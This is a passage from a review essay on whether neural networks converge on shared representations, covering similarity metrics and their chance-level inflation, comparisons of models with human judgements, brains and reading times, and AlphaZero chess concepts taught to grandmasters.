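Circuits and other findings from one network are more likely to apply to another if both represent the world in the same way. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on the same statistical model of reality as they grow. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. Photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and a good enough network would model the reality that produces them.

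### Three reasons to expect convergence

The first reason is that every task rules out some representations. A network that only has to tell day from night can rely on average brightness, but one that also has to name animals and judge distances needs more than that. The more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations work for all of them.

The second is capacity. If one representation is best for a given kind of training, a large network is more likely to get close to it, while small networks may learn different approximations.

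Greater capacity could also lead networks to represent the world differently, since a large network can fit the same data in many complicated ways. The third reason is meant to address this. Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks.

They also show mathematically that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, *a* and *b*, occurred close together in time. The best representation then gives them a similarity of

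log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + a constant,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur together. If every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and different events never produce the same ones, pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on sentences would therefore learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. Huh and colleagues' own example is the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

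Other theoretical work gives size a smaller role. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) derive that networks converge when they learn by predicting one view of something from another. Their result requires the networks to agree on which views belong together, and they hope to establish this choice, "not scale alone", as the way to get shared representations. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes one of the proofs.

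Equal performance doesn't guarantee the same representations either. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small networks trained to read handwritten digits reached matching accuracy, but their representations depended on their training history even after 50,000 updates. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because reading digits is a single easy task that networks can do with many different representations.

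### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, giving the vision models only the pictures and the language models only the captions.

The two models' activations have different dimensions, so the researchers compared neighbours instead. For each item *i*, they listed the *k* pictures whose activations were most similar to those of picture *i*, and the *k* captions whose activations were most similar to those of caption *i*. If *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ are the two lists, the *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average over all items of

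|*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*,

the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. If a photograph of a lighthouse has ten neighbours in each model and three of them are the same items, it scores 0.3.

Unrelated models would also share some neighbours by chance. With *k* = 10 and 1,024 items, each of the ten neighbours in one list has a 10/1,023 probability of being in the other, so the expected overlap is the same fraction, about 0.01.

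Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, and more detailed captions raised the overlap further. But the highest scores were only about 0.16, meaning the two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. That is 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

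### Scores that rise by chance

Many studies of representational similarity use global scores, which compare all the items at once. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), tabulates the similarity of every pair of items for each network and measures how well the two tables match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common.

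One cause is width. Suppose two unrelated networks assign random vectors with *d* dimensions to *n* items. In each table, the *n* entries that compare an item with itself are about *d*, and the roughly *n*² other entries are typically about √*d* in size, with random signs. When we multiply the two tables entry by entry and add up the products, the random entries cancel and the self-comparisons contribute *nd*². The squares of the entries in either table add up to about *nd*² + *n*²*d*. CKA is the first sum divided by the second:

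*nd*² / (*nd*² + *n*²*d*) = *d* / (*n* + *d*).

This is close to *d*/*n* when *d* is much smaller than *n*. For 1,024 items, the chance levels are:

| Width, *d* | CKA | Neighbour overlap, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the inflation is probably smaller in practice. But two wide networks will still tend to look more alike than two narrow ones.

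The other cause is depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers will match, so researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer network give 1,920. If each comparison independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a high score by luck, the chance of at least one such score would be 13% for the small pair and 85% for the large pair. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the comparisons aren't independent and the real difference is smaller.

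Gröger and colleagues corrected for both causes with a shuffling test. They randomly reassigned the captions to the pictures, which destroys any real correspondence but leaves the width and depth of the networks unchanged. They then compared all the layers again, kept the best score, and repeated this many times. The threshold is the score that only 5% of the results exceed. A real score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a higher one becomes

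(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

For example, a small pair of networks with a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 would get a corrected score of 0.20. A larger pair with a score of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.80 would get 0.25. The correction would shrink the larger pair's advantage from 0.25 to 0.05.

The researchers applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that capable networks increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), a news article from Brbić's university, the researchers discussed the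 findings with the original authors before publishing, and Brbić called the response "very constructive".

The shuffling test doesn't remove every kind of trivial agreement. Even untrained language models may respond similarly when given the same text, and shuffling would destroy that similarity along with anything learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models had a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Comparisons between models that receive the same input therefore need untrained copies as a second control.

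### Relations and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared CKA with neighbour overlap. CKA is global and depends on how similar items are, while neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, since it records only which items are related. The fair comparison would be between neighbour overlap and a global score that also ignores distances.

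For this they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. Two unrelated trees would share about two links, a score of 0.002. After the same shuffling correction, all 204 pairs scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with capability, as neighbour overlap did. The rank correlation between the tree scores and neighbour overlap was 0.968.

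But much of the tree reflects local structure. An item's link to its nearest neighbour is always part of the tree, because it is that item's shortest link. Two items can be each other's nearest neighbour and share a link, so at least 512 of the 1,023 links join nearest neighbours. The two scores therefore count many of the same links, which may partly explain their high correlation.

You and colleagues also tested how much distances matter. They kept the shared neighbours and shared links, but gave each one a weight of

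exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ is stricter.

| τ | Weight if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 5% |

Some fall is inevitable because the weights shrink as τ does. Judging from the percentages, the lengths typically seem to differ by about 10 to 20%, which is not a large disagreement. More importantly, agreement rose less steeply with capability as the distances had to match more closely, both for neighbours and for trees. More capable networks agree better on which items belong together, but there is much less sign that they converge on exactly how far apart those items are.

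### How fine the agreement is

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of items being compared. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items to 15 million and kept *k* at 10. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

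When the researchers let *k* grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on fine distinctions. Likewise, with a million items, the link with capability disappeared at *k* = 10 but returned when *k* was 1% of the collection. Even in the original test, overlap stopped rising with recent language models that did better on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

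In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) think the captions explain part of this. Across 21 language models, scores on a test of general knowledge correlated at 0.46 with overlap on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. The correlation rose to 0.66 with detailed captions written by people, and was still 0.59 when a language model cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Clean captions also raised the overlap itself above 0.3 for the best pairs, while two models of the same kind overlap at about 0.5. Scores on mathematics problems had no significant link to overlap. Since this study also used 1,024 items, it restores the trend only for broad categories.

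### Galaxies as a test

To test whether networks agree because they have found something real, researchers need an independent list of the properties the networks should represent. Astronomers have one for galaxies, but nobody has one for everyday photographs and captions. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave eleven families of models images of the same galaxies from different telescopes. The models ranged from about 10 million to 28 billion parameters. The researchers also compared the image models with one trained on spectra, which record how a galaxy's light is spread over wavelengths.

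Linear probes could generally recover more information about the galaxies' mass, distance and star formation from larger models, though only one model family had trained substantially on galaxy images. Models that did better on these probes also had more neighbour overlap between telescopes, and between images and spectra. This held after the researchers accounted for the number of parameters, so the overlap was associated with what a model had learned and not just with its size. CKA mostly showed no such pattern.

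Some models were exceptions. Larger models in the DINOv3 family were more like the large model that had trained them and less like models from other families. In PaliGemma, which combines a vision model with a language model, adding parameters to the language part did not improve the information about galaxies.

Shared neighbours were a poor guide to whether a finding transfers. Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, found more overlap than expected by chance in all 139 comparisons, across 36 models. They then fitted linear probes for redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light that indicates its distance, on one telescope's images. The probes explained about half of the variation when tested on images from the same telescope, but on the other telescope's images every probe did worse than guessing the average redshift for every galaxy. After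 accounting for width and architecture, the researchers found no more overlap in larger models.

Both results can be true. Suppose one network places galaxies on a flat map with redshift increasing to the right, and another uses the same map turned by 90 degrees. Every galaxy has the same neighbours on both maps, but a probe that reads redshift from horizontal position works only on the first.

### From agreement to understanding

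Representing the world in the same way doesn't by itself make networks understandable. Two copies of the same network have identical representations, but having both makes neither any clearer. Convergence could save researchers work by letting them apply what they learn about one network to others, or it could make the concepts themselves more familiar.

There is fairly good evidence that directions found in one network can be reused in another if researchers first work out how the two networks' directions correspond. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this with directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word. They fitted a rotation between pairs of language models on 6,000 words and used it to carry over the directions for 300 other words. Pushing a model towards one word also changes the probability of many others.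 For example, a push towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". The side effects of the rotated directions had a correlation of 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own directions. The best linear map, which can also stretch the space, reached 0.85.

The researchers took directions from four language models, three of them trained only on text, and added them to an image-and-text model's internal representation of one half of a picture of two dogs. In 92% of tests, the model reported the new object only in that half. But agreement between language models stopped rising at about 1 billion parameters, so further growth may not make it easier to reuse directions across models.

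Whether people would find the shared concepts familiar depends partly on why networks agree. The natural abstraction hypothesis would attribute the agreement to the structure of the world, which people also learn from. Huh and colleagues give an example that seems to fit this explanation. The patterns in which colours occur together in photographs, and colour words in text, both produce an arrangement of colours close to the one people perceive.

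Networks may instead agree because people made their training data. Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, say that fully independent training data is unattainable for today's large models, and they leave open whether models agree because of shared data or shared reality. Koepke and colleagues expect models trained on overlapping internet data to agree on broad categories. Murphy and Brostow's results for vision models also fit this explanation. Image classifiers that had never seen text still partly shared directions with language models, and the transferred directions had 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own. But those classifiers had learned 1,000 categories that people chose and named, and vision models trained without labels showed no such agreement.

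The galaxy results suggest that shared training data isn't the whole explanation, because most of the models had hardly trained on galaxies. Researchers' choices may also contribute. Huh and colleagues note that developers often aim for human-like systems, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

If networks agree because they learned from the same human writing, the concepts they share are probably ones that people have, which would make the networks easier to understand. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) suggests that studying networks trained on language could therefore teach people something about themselves. But the agreement might not last in networks that learn less from human data. If networks agree because they are representing the same world, the agreement should be more durable, but the best representation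 of the world could include concepts that nobody has yet.

It can be hard to tell what concept a network represents, even when the concept looks familiar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state is active for dogs, and also for horses in poor light. It could represent dogs and sometimes activate in error, or it could correctly represent "a dog, or a horse in poor light". Finding the same pattern in a second network would not settle the question, just as finding InceptionV1's disputed cat-and-car neuron in every vision model would not settle what that neuron detects. Landau and Keren think the answer depends on what the rest of the network does with the state, so finding it requires tracing the state's effects.

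The comparisons between vision and language are also limited to what captions describe. Koepke and colleagues found that vision models agree strongly on fine distinctions that language models don't share, even when the captions run to hundreds of words. Some of these distinctions, such as the pose of a car, are familiar to people. Researchers could test whether all of them are by showing people images that several strong vision models group together and asking what the images have in common.

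## Comparisons of large models with human behaviour and brains

If large networks agree with one another because they learn concepts that people also use, they should become more like people as they grow. Researchers have tested this by comparing the mistakes and similarity judgements of networks with those of people. They have also used networks' activations to predict brain recordings, and used language models' word predictions to estimate how long people take to read each word. Larger models are more human-like on some of these measures and less on others.

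### Errors on distorted images

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 52 image classifiers and 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise. The participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". The short exposure makes the comparison fairer, because these networks process an image in a single pass, but people might have done better with more time.

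Earlier networks had done much worse than people on such images. The best of the 52 networks matched or beat people on most of the image sets. The size of the training set, which ranged from 1 million to 1 billion images, mattered more than the architecture.

A network can be as accurate as a person and still make different mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also measured *error consistency*,

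(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where a person and a network agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each gets 95% of images right. They would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, by chance. If half of their errors fall on the same images, they agree on 95%, and the error consistency is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. If none of their errors coincide, they still agree on 90% of images, but the error consistency is slightly below zero.

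On the five sets where people still outperformed the networks, including sketches and silhouettes, more accurate networks made more human-like errors. This pattern did not hold on the other 12, where networks had overtaken people. Greater accuracy may therefore make a network's errors more human-like only until the network catches up with people.

Networks with very different architectures mostly made the same errors. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, came closest to people overall. The amount of data can't be the only reason. A classifier called Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and beat people by a wide margin, but its errors were not much like people's.

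These networks are much older than today's chatbots that accept images. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) proposes a "human-centred" range of unfamiliar images for comparing human and machine errors, and researchers could also use this range to test newer models.

### Which parts of an image matter

People and networks can give the same answer for different reasons. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the parts of a photograph that influence 84 classifiers with maps of the parts that people consider important. Most of the human maps came from a game in which a player revealed parts of a photograph until a network recognised the object. The researchers mapped how strongly each classifier's answer depended on each pixel. They correlated these maps with the human ones and divided the result by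 0.66, the correlation between maps from different groups of people. A score of 100% would mean that a network agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

A network called DenseNet121 had the highest score, 38%. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to score lower. The most accurate, a ConvNeXt that labelled 85.8% of photographs correctly, scored 22%, the same as a network that labelled only 63% correctly. Only half of the networks beat a control that used the average of all the human maps for every photograph. This average map mostly marks the centre. People tended to choose animals' faces and the working parts of tools, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

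Sensitivity to single pixels is a crude measure of what a network uses, so the decline could partly reflect how newer architectures respond to small changes. But a further experiment that didn't use these measurements found the same trend. It gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether an image showed an animal when only some of its important pixels were visible. The researchers compared how quickly people and networks became accurate as more pixels were revealed, and more accurate networks were again less like people.

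Fel and colleagues suggest that the newest networks may be better than people at the task, or may use shortcuts in the photographs, such as recognising a boat by the water around it. They reversed the decline with a training method they call the neural harmonizer, which penalises a network for relying on different parts of an image than people do. This raised one vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and improved its accuracy.

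### Which object is the odd one out

Judgements of similarity depend less on how well a network names objects. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people, who each saw sets of three photographs and picked the one least like the others. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone would pick the candelabra. A network's odd one out is the image outside the pair with the most similar activations. Guessing would match people's choices 33% of the time, and the highest possible score is about 67% because people often disagree.

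A network's score had almost no correlation with its accuracy at labelling photographs (0.10) or its number of parameters. The training objective made a large difference even when the architecture stayed the same, and so did the training data. Two other collections of human judgements gave the same results.

The researchers then fitted a linear transformation of each network's activations to some of the human choices and tested it on objects left out of the fit. Networks trained on the largest datasets now scored 60–61.5%, about four fifths of the way from chance to the maximum. Those trained on captioned images scored about the same with 400 million images as with 6.6 billion, so even more data probably wouldn't close the remaining gap.

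This also gives some idea of which human concepts can be read from a network. Muttenthaler and colleagues described people's choices with 45 dimensions, such as how much an object has to do with animals or sport. In most networks, a linear regression on the activations predicted more than 70% of the variation in the most important dimensions. It did worse on less important ones, such as those for sports equipment and royal objects.

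Researchers have since trained networks to agree with people. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) found that simply fitting people's choices made the activations less useful for other tasks, so it added a term to the training objective that keeps each image's near neighbours close. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), this brought the network closer to human judgements and improved its performance on several vision tasks.

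*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, describes a method that accounts for how certain people are when they pick the odd one out of three images. People agree about a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but not about a knife, a table and a candelabra. A network that learned only the most popular answer could be equally confident in both cases. The method can make a network more human-like without making it larger, by adjusting how similar its representations of images are to match people's uncertainty as well as their choices. It uses 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people.

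### Predicting the visual cortex

Researchers compare a network with a brain by showing both the same images and fitting a linear probe that predicts each biological neuron's response from one layer's activations.

More accurate classifiers once predicted these responses better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this had reversed. Among the 135 networks they tested on recordings from two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, the more accurate ones tended to make worse predictions. In highly accurate networks, the units that best matched the monkeys' neurons responded strongly to backgrounds, whereas the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually appear near faces. Harmonized networks made the best predictions, explaining 50–60% of the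 variation.

Each monkey saw only 14 images, and the researchers recorded from areas known for responding to faces, but they found the same decline in three other sets of recordings. The bigger problem is that the 135 networks differ in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, therefore trained over 600 networks themselves, varying the number of parameters and the amount of data separately. They scored each on how well it predicted four regions of the visual cortex and on whether it confused the same objects as primates do. If *C* is the training compute in units of 10¹³ operations, the scores roughly follow

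behaviour = 1 − 1.4/*C*^0.06

brain = 0.48 − 0.55/*C*^0.16.

| Training compute (operations) | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The behaviour score keeps rising towards 1, but the brain score levels off at 0.48. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Adding data helped more than adding parameters. They estimate that ten times the compute is best used on about five times as much data and a network twice as large.

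The controlled experiment found a plateau instead of a decline, so adding parameters alone probably doesn't make networks less brain-like. The decline Linsley and colleagues found may come from other changes in how developers design and train accurate networks, or from differences between the recordings. Either way, the evidence from vision supports the claim in the title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025).

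### Reading times

People take longer to read words they don't expect. A language model measures how unexpected a word is by its *surprisal*,

−log₂ *P*(word, given the earlier words).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Researchers predict reading times from simple properties such as word length, then add each word's surprisal under a model and measure how much the predictions improve.

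In *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, Oh and Schuler (2022) tested how well surprisal from 17 language models predicts human reading times. The models came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families and had 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who read short stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. Within each family, the fit got worse with each increase in model size.

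The larger models predicted names, other nouns and adjectives too well to match human reading times. After "Elvis", for example, a large model gives "Presley" a very high probability, which implies that readers will hardly pause, but people slow down at names, perhaps because a name brings so much to mind. For nouns and adjectives, average surprisal typically differed by more than 2 bits between the smallest and largest models, so the largest gave the correct word more than four times the probability.

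*Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) repeated the analysis with four model families and four collections of reading times. The effect was strongest for the rarest fifth of words. Larger models predicted these words better by using more of the earlier text and learning stronger associations between nearby words.

Larger models become less human-like than smaller ones only as training continues. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) tested Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters at many points in training. Most fitted reading times best after about 2 billion tokens, when size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, at 300 billion tokens, the fit got worse with every increase in size.

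Oh and Schuler also trained some much smaller models, and among the smallest the trend reversed. The fit improved with size up to a model with only two layers and 192 dimensions, and then got worse. When they plotted fit against how well each model predicted text, models of different sizes fell on a single curve. So the fit seems to depend on how well a model predicts text, whether that comes from more parameters or more training. As prediction improves, the fit first rises and then falls.

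### Brain activity during a story

Brain recordings give the opposite result for language models. Antonello, Vaidya and Huth (2023), in *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI*, used models' activations to predict fMRI scans, which track blood flow in the brain, of people taking in the same words. Larger models improved the predictions by 15% over smaller ones, and each tenfold increase in size helped by about the same amount. Predictions from models of speech sounds improved with size by a similar amount.

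Electrodes on the surface of the brain give more precise timing than fMRI. In one study, ten epilepsy patients who had these electrodes for medical reasons listened to a 30-minute podcast. Researchers used the activations of 20 language models, with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, to predict the signals at 160 electrodes. Predictions improved with model size up to about 7 billion parameters, then levelled off. The improvement also appeared within the GPT-Neo family, whose models share their training text. It remained when the researchers reduced every model's activations to 50 dimensions, so the greater width of larger models doesn't fully explain it. The researchers suspect the levelling off is partly due to the podcast, whose 5,000 words contain few examples of rare constructions.

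As the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT models grow, they get better at predicting brain activity and worse at predicting reading times. Both trends can hold because researchers predict reading times from surprisal, which comes from the model's final output, but predict brain activity from whichever layer works best. For most electrodes, the best layer was in the first quarter of the largest GPT-Neo model and relatively later in smaller models. The later layers of large models may be increasingly specialised for predicting the next word, in ways that have little to do with how people process language.

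A brain score also doesn't penalise a model for having features that don't match the brain. Suppose a brain signal depends equally on three independent features. A small model has 100 features, including two of the three, and a large model has 10,000, including all three. Researchers can predict two thirds of the signal from the small model and all of it from the large one, but the share of the model's features that match the brain falls from 2% to 0.03%. A rising score is good evidence that larger models contain more of the information the brain uses, but not that they are more like brains overall. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) also argues against relying too much on brain scores.

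As in vision, training on human data can improve the match. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that training on fMRI scans also helps to predict electrode recordings, so the benefit isn't limited to one way of measuring the brain.

### Where likeness peaks

Some of these results look like Olah's curve, but for similarity to people rather than understandability. The fit to reading times rises and then falls, and networks' agreement with people about which parts of an image are important peaked at DenseNet121. Networks' errors on distorted images stopped becoming more human-like on the sets where networks had outperformed people.

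A simple explanation is that a weak model becomes more like people as it approaches their ability at a task, and less like them once it exceeds it. If so, the peak should come at a different point for each task. A two-layer language model is far below human level at almost everything, yet its next-word probabilities fit human reading times better than those of much larger models. A model could be well past the peak for predicting words and still be approaching it for harder tasks, so the "human level" on Olah's horizontal axis is unlikely to be a single point.

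This would also explain why similarity judgements show no peak. People's choices define the right answer in the odd-one-out task, so a network can't diverge from people by outperforming them.

### Human-like but opaque

A system that resembles people isn't necessarily easy to understand. Neuroscientists still can't explain most of what the human brain does, and Linsley and colleagues acknowledge that using a network to model the visual system replaces one black box with another. By contrast, an engineer can follow every step a computer's processor takes, even though it multiplies in binary, which hardly anyone does in their head.

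A network can resemble humans without being easier to understand. Networks trained on captioned images, such as CLIP, were among the most human-like in their errors and similarity judgements, but in tests with human participants, their parts were no easier to understand than those of ordinary classifiers. However, Colin and colleagues found clearer features in networks that agreed with people about broad categories.

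A network's similarity to people can still help users predict what it will do. If it confuses the same objects as people do, a user can guess when it will fail without knowing anything about its internals. But such guesses can be wrong where the network and people differ. For example, someone who assumes that a classifier recognises boats by their hulls will be surprised when it reports a boat in a picture of empty water.

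Training networks to resemble people might also make their features easier to name. Linsley and colleagues looked for the features that a ResNet-50 used to predict the responses of monkey neurons. The most important were parts of faces, arms and heads in a harmonized version, and backgrounds, edges and a mixture of head, body, arm and hand in the ordinary version. The harmonized features seem clearer, but this is only one pair of networks, and no participants rated the features. A better test would harmonize copies of one network to different degrees and give their features to participants in the clicking task. If scores rose with the degree of harmonization, likeness to people would probably be making the features clearer.

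## Chess evidence for concepts that humans lack

A network that behaves unlike people might have concepts they lack, or it might just be worse at the task. To rule out the second possibility, researchers need a network that is clearly better than people at something. Chess programs have played better than people for decades. Older ones relied on rules that programmers wrote, but DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random parameters and learned only by playing against itself. Any human concepts it has can't have come from human games or labels, whereas language models and image classifiers could have learned theirs from human data.

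Chess is also a good test because centuries of theory and millions of recorded games give a fair idea of what people know about it. Players can check a surprising move by playing on from it, while a surprising claim in medicine is harder to check.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The search program uses the network to explore how the game might continue. Together they play at a superhuman level, so some of AlphaZero's strength comes from the search's calculation rather than the network's concepts.

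### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, fitted linear probes for chess concepts to each of the 20 layers in the main part of the network, at many points over a million training steps. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine with hand-written functions for scoring things like king safety, and wrote 116 more themselves, such as whether a player has a pawn pinned to the king. They fitted each probe to up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that favored using few of a layer's 16,384 activations.

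Probes could read many of these concepts from the network. The 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that from 64,000 training steps onwards, a probe halfway through the network explained over 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Other probes could tell whether a player was in check or could capture the opponent's queen. Probes typically did badly on the raw description of the board and on the untrained network, but improved rapidly on the network from about 32,000 training steps. The network had therefore learned to compute something closely related to these concepts.

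McGrath and colleagues also used the number of each type of piece on the board to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. By 128,000 training steps, the weights on the pieces were close to the values that beginners learn. King safety and mobility became important later than piece values. One of the researchers, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, noticed the same order when he compared games between early versions of AlphaZero, before seeing the other results.

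The match with human concepts weakened in several places. As AlphaZero got stronger, its agreement with Stockfish's score for threats rose and then fell. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material (the value of the pieces) became harder to read from the later layers. A few concepts, mostly about pawns, were never readable. When the researchers split the later layers' activations into components without human labels, they couldn't explain most of the components.

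In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones.

These results don't show that the later layers contain concepts that humans lack. A network may use a familiar concept in its early layers and then discard it, and a probe that can use only a few activations will do badly on a concept that involves pieces all over the board, such as pawns. Stockfish's scores are also only one version of the human concepts. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 where the probe favoured White too much, White could take Black's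 queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore this because Stockfish's search continues until a series of captures is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to anticipate the capture, a difference that any chess player could understand.

### Finding candidates for new concepts

Probes can only find concepts that someone has thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first released as a preprint in 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass on to another, and represent it as a direction in activation space.

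To decide which layers to search, they ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's own games through the network. They counted the independent directions covered by each set's activations. In layer 19, the human games covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269, about 5% more. The raw board descriptions showed no such difference (730 and 728), so the difference arose inside the network. The extra directions aren't necessarily useful concepts, but they helped narrow the search.

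The researchers chose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61% against the weaker. For each position, AlphaZero's search produced a preferred line of play and some worse ones. The researchers looked for the direction *v* with the smallest total weight for which

*v* · (activations in the preferred line) > *v* · (activations in a worse line)

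at every step. Suppose a layer had only three units, and the second was always more active in the preferred line while the other two went up and down. The direction would then use only the second unit. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

This produces many directions, including known concepts and ones that fit only a single position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

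To test whether a concept was *teachable*, the researchers found other positions where the same direction separated good lines from bad ones. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It learned faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

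To test whether a concept was novel, the researchers tried to rebuild its direction from the main directions in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 18 in every 1,000 passed both tests. Passing doesn't guarantee that a concept is new to people, because grandmasters may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

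### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach some of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first attempted the puzzles without help, then saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, but no name or description of the concept. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

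| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
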